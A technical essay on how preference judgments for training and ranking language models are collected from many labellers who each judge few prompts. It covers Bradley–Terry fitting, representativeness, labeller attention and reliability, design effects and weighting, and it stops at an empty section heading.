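# Eliciting preference judgments from people who can each assess only a few prompts

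## Preference data gathered from many people who each judge little

Developers of large language models ask people which of several responses to a prompt they prefer, and use the answers to train and rank the models. The best-known such training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Users can write an endless variety of prompts, and a model can answer each in countless ways, but one person can carefully compare only a handful of responses. Covering more prompts and responses therefore requires asking more people, whose preferences differ.

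Two research fields study this problem. Machine learning researchers call the people who answer questions "annotators" and mostly want to predict what they would choose. Social choice theorists, who study how to turn many people's preferences into a common decision, call them "voters" and ask whether the decision treats them fairly. Here, "labeller" covers both terms, and a "judgment" is one labeller's answer to one question.

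### From one judgment to a trained model

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) includes the example prompt "I'm struggling with a loss" with two responses. One consoles the user through faith; the other is secular and points out that healing takes time. A labeller who reads both and picks the secular one has made a pairwise comparison, the most common kind of judgment in preference data.

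*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used labellers' preferences to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The researchers first fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on sample answers that labellers had written. Labellers then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers pooled the comparisons from all labellers and used them to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Finally, the language model answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. The trained model is a policy, which means that it gives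 a probability distribution over responses for each prompt.

Labellers never see the answers used in this last step. The reward model judges them instead, so a modest number of labellers' choices can change how a very large model behaves. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, labellers preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters.

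To get from picks to scores, researchers need an assumption about how people choose. Call the utility u(x) a number for how good response x is for a given person. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, says that the person picks x over y with probability

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \sigma\big(\beta(u(x) - u(y))\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where β sets how sharply choices follow utility. Let β be 4 and let utilities run from 0 to 1. Someone who values the secular response at 0.9 and the religious one at 0.1 picks the secular one with probability σ(3.2), about 96%. Someone lukewarm, who values them at 0.6 and 0.5, picks it with probability σ(0.4), about 60%. With β near zero both people would be tossing coins. With a very large β both would pick the secular response nearly every time, and nobody could tell the keen person from the lukewarm one by watching them choose.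 Since only the difference in utility enters the formula, a comparison also never shows whether the person likes both responses or neither.

Ouyang and colleagues fitted their reward model with the same formula. The penalty for each comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the reward model's score and β is absorbed into its scale. The penalty is 0.04 when the chosen response scores 3.2 higher than the rejected one and 3.24 when it scores 3.2 lower, in which case training pushes hard to reverse the order. The score depends only on the prompt and the response, not on who made the choice.

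That omission is harmful only if people often disagree. Suppose 60 of 100 labellers pick the secular response and 40 the religious one. The best fit to the pooled data puts the secular score about 0.4 higher, whether the labellers are split into two firm camps or all lean only slightly towards the secular response.

Training methods have changed since 2022, but they still use human preference judgments. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" first among the tasks that workers on data platforms do to improve its models. Many alignment datasets still assume the Bradley–Terry model, according to the review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026).

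### How few judgments each person gives

If n labellers each give t judgments (the per-person budget), a pooled reward model is trained on all n × t comparisons together. Its formula is the same whether a thousand people each answer once or ten people each answer a hundred times.

Early language-model training relied on relatively few people who each judged many prompts. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and the reward model's training data covered 33,000 prompts, so an even split would have given each contractor about 800. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of its data. The researchers judged those workers by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and kept the workers they liked for the rest of the project.

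To test whether so few people's preferences would generalise to others, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and predicted the choices of the group left out. Accuracy was 69.6% for the left-out groups, only slightly below the 72.4% for labellers in the training groups. This is decent evidence that the labellers had similar tastes, but weak evidence about anyone else's, because the labellers had all passed the same screening test. The researchers wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and themselves.

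Public platforms collect a few votes from each of many people. Chatbot Arena is a website where a visitor types any prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that the site had gathered about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. The site is meant to rank models, not train them, and it uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a leaderboard with one score for each model. The total has since passed 3 million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), but the growth has come mostly from more visitors. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, counted about 1.8 million votes from 492,000 voter identifiers in a log from May 2023 to August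 2024, an average of 3.7 each.

The figure of 3.7 votes per visitor overstates how many the typical visitor casts. On pairs of models whose versions never changed, the busiest 1% of identifiers accounted for 22% of the votes, leaving about 2.5 votes for each of the others. The identifiers are based on network addresses, so people in an office that shares a connection may count as one voter, and a person with a phone and a laptop may count as two.

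On Polis, an open-source platform for public consultation, participants write short comments on a topic and mark whether they agree or disagree with the comments of others. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) reports that when Taiwan used Polis to discuss the regulation of ride-sharing, participants submitted 197 comments and each voted on an average of 10.57 of them, or about 5%. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method that uses Polis to gather principles from the public and then fine-tunes a language model to follow them.

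Newer datasets, gathered from a few thousand people who were paid or otherwise attracted, fall between the hired pool and the open website. PRISM (2024) paired 1,500 people with 21 models on topics that often touch on values. Zhang and colleagues built a larger successor, Community Alignment, with paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India who chose the best of four responses at each turn of a conversation. In *Rushes*, Xu, Leandro and colleagues (2026) instead recorded what players chose in AI-generated story games, which took no effort beyond playing.

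| Dataset | People | Judgments | Judgments per person | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data (2022) | 115 | 169,352 | about 1,470 (mean) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 | 233,319 | 67 (median) | Zhang and colleagues |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | 27,172 | 19 (median) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Taiwan ride-sharing on Polis | thousands in the wider programme | votes on 197 comments | 10.57 (mean) | Halpern and colleagues |
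| Rushes (2026) | 8,167 | 44,226 | 5.4 (mean) | Xu and colleagues |
| Chatbot Arena, January 2024 | 90,051 | 243,329 | 2.7 (mean) | Chiang and colleagues |

The head count in the top row is uncertain, since Chiang and colleagues give 143 people for the same dataset, but the average stays above a thousand either way. A bigger problem is that the published data omit which annotator made each comparison. Analysts therefore cannot link any two picks to the same person, so for many purposes t might as well be 1. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) write in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that datasets typically drop these identifiers and that current practice extracts about one bit of information per voter.

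In PRISM and Anthropic's data, each prompt also went to only one annotator. When two people judge different prompts and give different answers, it is unclear whether they disagree. Community Alignment is unusual in having 2,582 prompts that were each judged by at least ten people.

### Three aims that share one name

People who worry about whose preferences end up in a model often say that the data should be representative. "Representative" can refer to three different aims, and a method can meet one while missing the others.

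Survey researchers usually call a panel representative when it resembles the population. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, whom the polling firm YouGov recruited to match each of five countries on age, gender, education and region. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) borrows from citizens' assemblies to test whether a model behaves differently when trained on the preferences of a panel that mirrors the public than when trained on those of everyone who happened to take part in PRISM. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, compare building a preference dataset to running a survey, and note that after 2022 the makers of major models almost entirely stopped reporting who their annotators were. Recruiting more people doesn't by itself make an unrepresentative panel representative. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered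 Large Language Models* mentions a group of annotators with a median age of 26, 89.1% of whom identified as male.

Economists and many machine learning theorists instead want the outcome that is best on average. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026), for example, defines the correct ranking of models as their order by average utility over all users and tasks. A large gain for a few people can then outweigh a small loss for many.

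Proportional representation aims to give each group with a shared view influence in proportion to its size. Halpern and colleagues apply this to choosing k comments to represent a discussion among n people. A group of n/k people who agree on a comment is large enough to claim one of the k places, so with 1,000 people and ten places, a group needs 100 people. Social choice theory has several formal tests that make this idea more precise. Polis's list of its most widely supported comments can fail badly at proportional representation, because a bloc of 51% can fill every place and leave the other 49% with none.

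When opinion splits 60/40, the aims lead to different policies. Suppose 60 out of every 100 people value the secular response to grief at 0.9 and the religious one at 0.1, and the other 40 have the opposite values. The secular response has an average utility of 0.58 and the religious one 0.42, so always giving the secular response maximizes average utility, but the 40 get 0.1 every time. A proportional policy would give the religious response in four conversations out of ten, and average utility would drop to about 0.52.

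If the 60 instead have only a weak preference, scoring the secular response 0.6 and the religious one 0.5, and the 40 keep their scores, the secular response's average falls to 0.40 and the religious one's rises to 0.66. The minority's favourite now has the higher average, but the proportional share is still six to four because it depends only on how many people prefer each response, not on how strongly they prefer it.

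A panel of 60 secular and 40 religious labellers matches this population exactly in both cases, but that does not determine which rule to apply or what result the rule will give. A representative panel is still worth having, because a skewed one can change the result. If a panel drawn from the lukewarm version had 90 secular and 10 religious labellers, the averages would be 0.55 for the secular response and 0.54 for the religious one, so even a correct calculation of average utility would lead to the wrong response.

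Proportionality also requires an output that can be divided among different views. A grieving user gets one answer, and few people would want a model to choose it at random. Proportionality makes more sense for a list of comments, a set of principles that guides training, or the mix of answers a model gives across many conversations.

OpenAI's CoVal dataset shows how aggregation can lose the minority views in a panel. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries, showed each of them up to 20 prompts, and asked them to rank four responses and to rate or write criteria for a good one. The full version of the dataset keeps criteria that contradict each other. The condensed version draws on the same people but keeps at most four criteria per prompt, the highest-rated compatible ones, and its creators warn that it "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives"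 among the participants.

The evidence suggests that carelessness explains only a minority of the disagreement in such data. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank cite an analysis of two public preference datasets in which more than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were due to plain error. If carelessness were the main cause, pooling would be the right remedy and the choice between aims would hardly matter.

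These aims compete, and each needs different data. Whether a panel resembles the population depends on who answers. Finding the best outcome on average requires knowing how much people care, and a single choice reveals little about that. Proportional representation depends on which views occur together in the same person, which is very hard to learn from someone who votes fewer than three times. Recruiting more people increases n, the number of participants, but not t, the number of judgments each person makes.

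## What limited attention does to a single judgment

Reading time is the first limit on asking each labeller for more judgments. In *FLASK* (2023), people graded model answers skill by skill, which took 257.8 seconds and cost $1.30 per query. At that pace, the median Community Alignment annotator's 67 judgments would take nearly five hours. Picking the better of two texts is quicker. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) timed experienced annotators on summaries of Reddit posts and found them much faster at comparing two summaries than at writing a critique or a summary of their own. Some answer formats collect more preferences in the same time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) got 86.7% more preferences by letting people compare whole groups of robot videos. It is easier to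 get more hours from paid contractors than from visitors to Chatbot Arena or Polis, who can leave at any time.

### Whether answers get worse as they pile up

Even people who agree to continue might stop paying attention. The cleanest evidence on this comes from conjoint experiments, in which respondents choose between two profiles with randomly set attributes and researchers estimate how much each attribute affects the choice. In 2015 political scientists had roughly 6,500 people from two online survey pools make 30 such choices in a row between hypothetical candidates for US president. If people had stopped reading the profiles, the attributes would have stopped affecting their choices. In the larger pool, a candidate's party shifted the chance of being picked by 26 percentage points in the first choice, 24 in the second and 23 in the thirtieth. For education the figures were 19, 15 and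 14. Most of the small decline came between the first and second choices, and the other pool showed the same pattern.

Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, in *Beyond the breaking point*, studied the number of attributes in each profile, using Senate candidates and hotel rooms. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, interpret this line of work as showing that adding choices or attributes increases the mental burden only a little. But many of the respondents were practised survey takers, and a profile is a short table, which takes less effort to read than two long model responses.

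Labels seem to become less reliable over longer campaigns. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of them also began to give the same label in longer runs, a common sign of inattention. Speed had little to do with the decline, since the students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. Agreement was higher when they labelled a tweet at around the same time. It was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. The late batches ran into coursework deadlines and stretched over weeks, so the effects of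 tiredness, distraction and scheduling are hard to separate.

Evidence on side-by-side judgments of model responses is thin. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that quality fell by 0.08 an hour with plain two-way choices, but five annotators per group is too few to show much. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) found little drift within a batch when two annotators marked phrases in research papers as annoying or not, but they changed their labels on 19 and 13 of 80 hidden repeats, about a fifth on average.

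### The same question twice

That rate is typical. Clayton and colleagues reran eight published conjoint studies with new respondents and repeated the first choice task as the sixth. On average, people gave the same answer 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, and the averages for the eight studies ranged from 73.0% to 80.7%. None of the 9,472 people across all their surveys reported noticing a repeat. The researchers had already dropped anyone who failed an attention check.

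Suppose each answer has a probability τ of being the opposite of what the person prefers. A person's two answers to the same question then agree with probability 1 − 2τ(1 − τ), so 75% agreement implies that τ is about 15%. These errors multiply every measured effect by 1 − 2τ, about 0.7, so an attribute that moves choices by 20 points appears to move them by 14.

Better questions don't seem to help much. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) found that an average of 23% of people changed their answer across 53 surveys, and that improved wording made no clear difference. To remove doubt about the preference itself, they then told respondents that candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice for them and the country, and asked them to vote for four offices on that basis. The best strategy is to vote for A every time, yet 45% of people did something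 else. Over eight versions of the experiment, about half chose in a way that no fixed rule would produce. Jenke and King conclude that some randomness is built into human choice. People may be more inclined to split their votes when the vote is hypothetical and has no consequences, so the share is probably lower for work that they take seriously.

Agreement rates among labellers of model outputs are consistent with this. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI project, labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time and the researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time. Two people with identical tastes who each slipped on 15% of choices would agree about 75% of the time, so slips alone could account for most of that disagreement. Someone checking the data afterwards might not recognise such slips as errors. Taking the majority vote of three labellers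 raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the project usually collected one label per comparison to cover more comparisons.

Attention checks catch only the crudest problem. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had people judge which of two arguments was more persuasive, and those who passed both checks still agreed on only 56% of pairs. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one annotator in PRISM scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, less consistent annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the gap in ratings may arise because someone who answers at random will average near the middle of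 the scale and look lenient about dangerous prompts, but it still distorts the pooled result.

Some people give judgments without reading what they are judging. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) used crowdworkers with approval ratings of at least 98% to label the stance of Reddit posts, and found several prolific workers labelling at random or by a fixed pattern. It removed anyone who matched the majority of the other seven labellers less than a quarter of the time. This filter is sensible when a post has a correct label, but applied to preferences it would also remove sincere people with unusual views, whom a proportional method is meant to count.

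With few judgments per person, the two cases are nearly impossible to tell apart. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated a reliability score for every annotator and found a tail of very low scores, most of them for people who had labelled too few samples for a stable estimate. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem in Community Alignment by testing attention directly, which isn't feasible when a visitor casts only three votes. In the training phase, 9.4% of tasks were attention tests, and annotators who failed two or more were excluded. The project removed over 350 people for failing quality or performance checks.

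Averaging over many labellers reduces the effect of independent errors, but not of pressures that bias everyone in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that strain from shared working conditions could be one such pressure. This is still a hypothesis, and it is hard to test because preference datasets rarely record breaks, workload or time on task.

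### Close calls and hidden differences

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, offers a model of what happens inside one such judgment. It works with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are 0 for a 50–50 split and about 0.4 for 60–40. For a given pair of responses,

$$\text{log-odds of the choice} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta.$$

Here Δ is the difference in value that the person would find after weighing everything relevant, and β is a nonnegative attention multiplier. The default η covers whatever tips the choice regardless of value, such as a habit of picking the first response or the more familiar format. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case where η is zero and β is the same for every pair. Xing lets both vary from pair to pair. The idea comes from the economics of rational inattention, in which people gather information only while it seems worth the effort, so β is low where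 checking takes a lot of effort. Xing uses the equation as an approximation and does not derive it in general from that theory.

Two pairs of responses, neither with a default, can get the same votes even when their gaps in value are very different. In one pair, the gap is 0.2 and the difference is easy to see, so β = 1. In the other, the gap is 2 because one response contains a serious error, but the error is hard to spot, so β = 0.1. The log-odds are 0.2 for both pairs, and 55% of labellers pick the better response. A reward model fitted to these votes scores the two responses in each pair as nearly equal.

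Limited attention can do more damage than understating the gaps between responses. In Xing's three-item example, the responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and the log-odds in favour of the better response are ε for A against B, ε for A against C, and 5ε for B against C. B and C might be short answers that differ in one glaring mistake, while A is a long answer that takes work to compare with either. With ε = 0.4, the numbers are as follows.

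| Pair | True gap | Attention β | Log-odds | Votes per 100 for the better response | Votes the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60 | 47 |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60 | 73 |
| B against C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88 | 75 |

The majority picks the better response in every pair. But if labellers see each pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their total wins, and A has 120 wins out of 200 while B has 128. B ranks first because its advantage over C is so easy to see. The fitted scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so training would push the language model towards the second-best response. More votes in the same proportions would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

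The fit fails because Bradley–Terry log-odds have to add up. If A leads B by 0.4 and B leads C by 2.0, then A must lead C by 2.4, but the votes give 0.4. Xing proves that a set of scores can reproduce the log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. Equal attention guarantees this when there are no defaults, since it only rescales the true values. Unequal attention usually breaks it. The fit then finds the scores whose log-odds are nearest to those from the votes, and what counts as nearest depends on which pairs people happened to see.

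### Why more votes do not settle it

A more sophisticated model of the same votes would not solve the problem, because the data determine only the total η + βΔ for each pair, and many combinations give the same total. If all defaults are zero, values of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C explain the votes in the table perfectly, but so do 100, 1 and 0 if attention was much lower whenever A was involved. The majorities still determine the order, but not how much better A is, which anyone maximizing average utility needs to know. If defaults can be nonzero, the votes don't determine even the order, since C could be the best of the three if labellers had strong enough habits in favour of A and B.

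Separating value from attention therefore requires more than passive votes, such as a measure of effort or an experiment that changes how closely people look. If a near-even split moves away from 50–50 when labellers get more time or help with checking, they had been missing a difference between the options.

Low attention also raises the number of labels needed, even when β is known. With no default and a small gap δ, the share of people choosing the better response exceeds one half by about βδ/4. The random error in a share based on n labels is about 1/(2√n). For the signal to stand out from the error, n has to be around 4/(βδ)² or more. Xing's formal bound has the same shape: to tell which of two responses is better with an error probability of at most α, one needs

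$$n \ge \frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2\delta^2}.$$

With a gap of 1, an attention multiplier of 0.1 and a 5% error rate, it takes at least 324 labels. Halving the attention multiplier raises the minimum to 1,296. For the same reason, an even split is a poor guide to which pair to ask about next. If the split comes from inattention, another label on that pair adds almost nothing, even though a 50–50 pair is the most informative under Bradley–Terry.

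Information grows roughly in proportion to the number of judgments and to the square of attention. Doubling a person's judgments therefore reduces the total information they provide if it cuts their attention by more than about 29%. If it halves their attention, they provide half as much information as before. In the experiment with 30 choices between candidates, by the end the effect of party had fallen by 11% and that of education by 25%. If attention fell in proportion, the thirtieth choice provided between 57% and 78% as much information as the first. On those numbers, fatigue is a weak reason to stop after a few short questions, and the time needed to read and check each response is a much stronger reason.

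### Votes, response times and gaze

Xing looked for traces of the model in two existing datasets. The first contained 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. Xing split the pairs' log-odds into a part that one score per model can reproduce and a cyclic part that no such scores can. The cyclic part is the amount by which log-odds summed around a loop of models differ from zero, and it made up 4.2% of the total variation. Chance alone produces some cyclic variation, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets in which Bradley–Terry held exactly. The cyclic part averaged 2.5% in these simulations, and fewer than 1% of them reached 4.2%.

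A single score per model therefore doesn't fully explain the votes, but using one loses only about 0.0034 bits per vote (a fair coin toss carries one bit), and some of that loss is sampling noise. The evidence against a single score is also weaker when ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). A discrepancy this small hardly matters for a leaderboard. It is less reassuring about individual responses, because averaging over thousands of prompts can hide the few where voters missed a serious flaw.

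The cycles also don't show that limited attention caused them, since Xing notes that pooling people and prompts can have the same effect. Suppose every voter is consistent and fully attentive. Half favour A over B by 4 in log-odds and see no difference between B and C, while the other half see no difference between A and B and favour B over C by 4. In the pooled votes, A leads B and B leads C by about 1.05 each, so additive scores would require A to lead C by about 2.1, but A leads C by 4. Checking whether cycles occur within individuals would help, but the typical Arena visitor casts too few votes for that.

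In the second dataset, by contrast, just 25 people made 31,854 comparisons, over a thousand each. They judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle, so the experimenters knew the true gap in each comparison. People's sensitivity to this gap varied by a factor of six. If that sensitivity is a fair measure of β, the least sensitive person would need to supply about 36 times as many labels as the most sensitive one to settle the same small difference.

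A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but practically none (0.0001 bits) about how much closer it was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap. People took 2.2 seconds on average for ties and 1.4 seconds for the widest gaps. As with a default option, people were more likely to choose the bar they looked at longer. At the same true gap, an extra second spent looking at one bar went with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, although people may also look longer at what they are about to choose.

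This is better support than the Arena votes give, because it rests on measurements other than the choices. But it concerns bars, not prose. Reading takes up much of the time with text, and in the Setswana data the interval between labels was almost the same for tweets the students agreed on and tweets they didn't.

If β were constant, people should repeat their choices more reliably when two options are further apart. But when Clayton and colleagues repeated questions, reliability barely changed with how much the profiles differed. This does not refute Xing, since profiles can differ a lot and still be equally attractive, but it suggests that some slips are unrelated to how hard the difference is to see. Choices alone could also never prove the model wrong, because it can fit any set of votes by adjusting η and β for each pair.

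## Many people with few judgments, or few people with many

With money for 1,000 judgments, a developer could ask 50 people for 20 each or 500 people for two each. A pooled reward model treats the two datasets the same way, but the 500 people represent the population much better, because answers from the same person tend to be similar. Someone who picks the secular response to a question about grief will probably lean the same way on a question about funerals, so their second answer adds less information about the population than another person's would.

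Let ρ be the correlation between two answers by the same person, and s² the variance of a single answer. The sum of one person's t answers then has variance ts² + t(t − 1)ρs², where the second term comes from answers that move together. Averaging over n people who answer independently of each other gives

$$\text{variance of the average} = \frac{s^2}{nt}\,\big[1 + (t-1)\rho\big].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of judgments by it gives the number of independent judgments that would be equally precise. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) credits this idea to Kish's work of 1965. With ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 4.8 for 20 judgments each and 1.2 for two each. The judgments from the 50 people are as precise as about 208 independent judgments, and those from the 500 people as precise as about 833. If 60% of all choices favour secular responses,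 the standard error is 3.4 percentage points with 50 people and 1.7 with 500.

In this example, a correlation of 0.2 means that people's personal rates of choosing the secular response average 60%, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. Such a correlation can arise without people being divided into rigid camps.

If one person's answers have correlation ρ with each other, they are equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent judgments, however many questions the person answers. When ρ = 0.2, that limit is five judgments per person, or 250 for fifty people. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) finds the same 1/ρ limit when a language model rates one item repeatedly. The correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

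Some differences between labellers don't affect how models rank. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had three fluent Bangla speakers rate how well emojis from eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences, for 6,960 ratings in all. The raters' average scores ranged from 2.86 to 4.35 out of 5, but this difference in generosity cancels out in a ranking because everyone rated every model. Differences in taste can still affect the ranking. One rater gave about a third of a point more for each extra emoji, while another gave no credit for extra emojis.

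A test that counts each sentence as fresh evidence finds significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models. A test that treats the three raters as a sample from a wider population finds none. With n raters and m sentences, the error in a model's average score has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}\times\text{rater}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}\times\text{sentence}}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{nm},$$

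so adding sentences does nothing about disagreement between raters over which model is better. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a conventional standard of reliability would take 27 raters, and that three raters could not meet it with any number of sentences. The figure of 27 is very rough, because it comes from how three people happened to differ, but the ceiling follows from the algebra.

*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) reports that, for the same number of judgments, a study with few annotators is less able to detect real differences even when analyzed correctly, and produces more false positives when analyzed incorrectly. Only 26 of the 95 studies it reviewed fully described how they divided the work among annotators.

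These losses matter because close comparisons already need a lot of data. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule of thumb that a 90% chance of detecting a difference between two models takes about 2.63/δ² independent judgments, where δ is how far the win rate is from 50%. Detecting a 56% win rate therefore takes about 731. With ρ = 0.2, the same precision would take about 880 judgments from 440 people who give two each, or 3,500 from 175 people who give 20 each.

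### The price of a new person

If people cost nothing to recruit, the best plan would be to take one judgment from each. But a developer has to find every labeller, screen them and explain the task before the first useful answer arrives. Suppose this costs A per person and each judgment costs c. The total cost is n(A + ct), and the number of judgments per person that buys the most precision is

$$t^* = \sqrt{\frac{A}{c}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

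Take a budget of £6,000, with £5 to bring in each person, 50p per judgment and ρ = 0.2.

| Judgments per person | People | Total judgments | Worth in independent judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,091 | 1,091 | 1,091 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,667 |
| 6 | 750 | 4,500 | 2,250 |
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 1,667 |
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 926 |

The best number of judgments per person is about six, but anything from three to 13 comes within about 12% of the best result. Longer sessions are better when the correlation is lower, and with ρ = 0.05 the best number rises to about 14. On a site like Chatbot Arena, visitors arrive unpaid and need no training, so A is close to zero and an average of fewer than three votes each is not wasteful.

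The formula is for estimating a population average, and other aims can justify asking each person for more judgments. Estimating ρ requires at least two answers from some people, and repeated answers also show how opinions are distributed.

### When a few people supply most of the answers

In practice, people rarely all give the same number of judgments. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* relied on a small core of crowdworkers, and volunteer contributions can be just as uneven. On Community Notes, where users of the social network X write and rate notes on misleading posts, 227,702 contributors had written about 1.6 million notes by the time of *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). One account, apparently automated, had written 33,186 of them, and a small group also supplied a disproportionate share of the ratings.

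Pooled fitting adds up the penalty over all comparisons, so a labeller who judges 50 comparisons has 25 times the weight of one who judges two. Suppose 60 of 100 labellers always pick secular responses and 40 always pick religious ones. Ten of those 40 judge 50 comparisons each, and everyone else judges two. Secular responses then win only 120 of 680 comparisons, or 18%, and the reward model learns to score religious responses higher.

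The simplest remedy is a cap on how many judgments from one person enter the fit. A cap of ten raises the secular share to 43%, still a minority, and a cap of two restores 60%. Capping discards data, however. Dividing each comparison by the number its labeller gave, written tᵢ for labeller i, keeps all of it:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{t_i}\sum_{j=1}^{t_i}\ell_{ij},$$

where ℓᵢⱼ is the penalty for that person's jth comparison. Everyone now has the same total influence, and the secular share is again 60%.

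Giving each person equal influence means that each answer from a labeller who gave 50 gets only a fiftieth of that person's weight. This loses little precision when the labeller's answers are correlated, because correlated answers should count for less anyway. If each labeller's answers in this example correlated at 0.2 instead of being completely fixed, the pooled average would be as precise as 82 independent judgments and the equally weighted average as precise as 178, close to the 196 achieved by the most precise weighting possible. Equal weighting loses more precision when many labellers answer only once, because a single mistake then counts as much as all of another person's answers.

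This can change a result if prolific labellers differ from the rest. When Ghafouri and colleagues averaged score differences within each annotator before averaging across annotators, no category moved by as much as one point. Results are easier to change when the contest is close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes can change which models top a leaderboard. Those votes were chosen for their effect on the ranking, but a single keen visitor could cast that many.

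Both remedies require knowing who cast which vote. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) analyses voting data that has no voter identities, so it has to treat every vote as coming from a different user.

### Weighting towards the population

Weights can also correct for groups that are over- or under-represented among the labellers. If people over 55 make up 40% of the population but only 200 of 1,000 labellers, each older labeller gets a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each younger labeller gets 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Suppose 70% of the older group and 30% of the younger group prefer religious responses. The unweighted share is 38%, and weighting raises it to the true 46%.

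This correction makes the estimate noisier, because the result now leans on fewer people. The effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2},$$

which equals n when all weights are the same. Here it is 1,000²/1,250 = 800. The standard error rises from about 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points, a small price for removing an error of eight. But if only 50 of the labellers were over 55, each would need a weight of 8 and the effective size would fall to about 280. At that point it makes more sense to recruit more older people than to keep amplifying the few already there. And if the two age groups held the same views, weighting would add the noise and correct nothing.

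When people also give several correlated judgments, the two losses roughly multiply. If 1,000 people with an effective sample size of 800 each give 20 answers, and each person's answers correlate at ρ = 0.2, their 20,000 judgments are equivalent to about 3,300 independent ones.

### How three collections chose people and budgets

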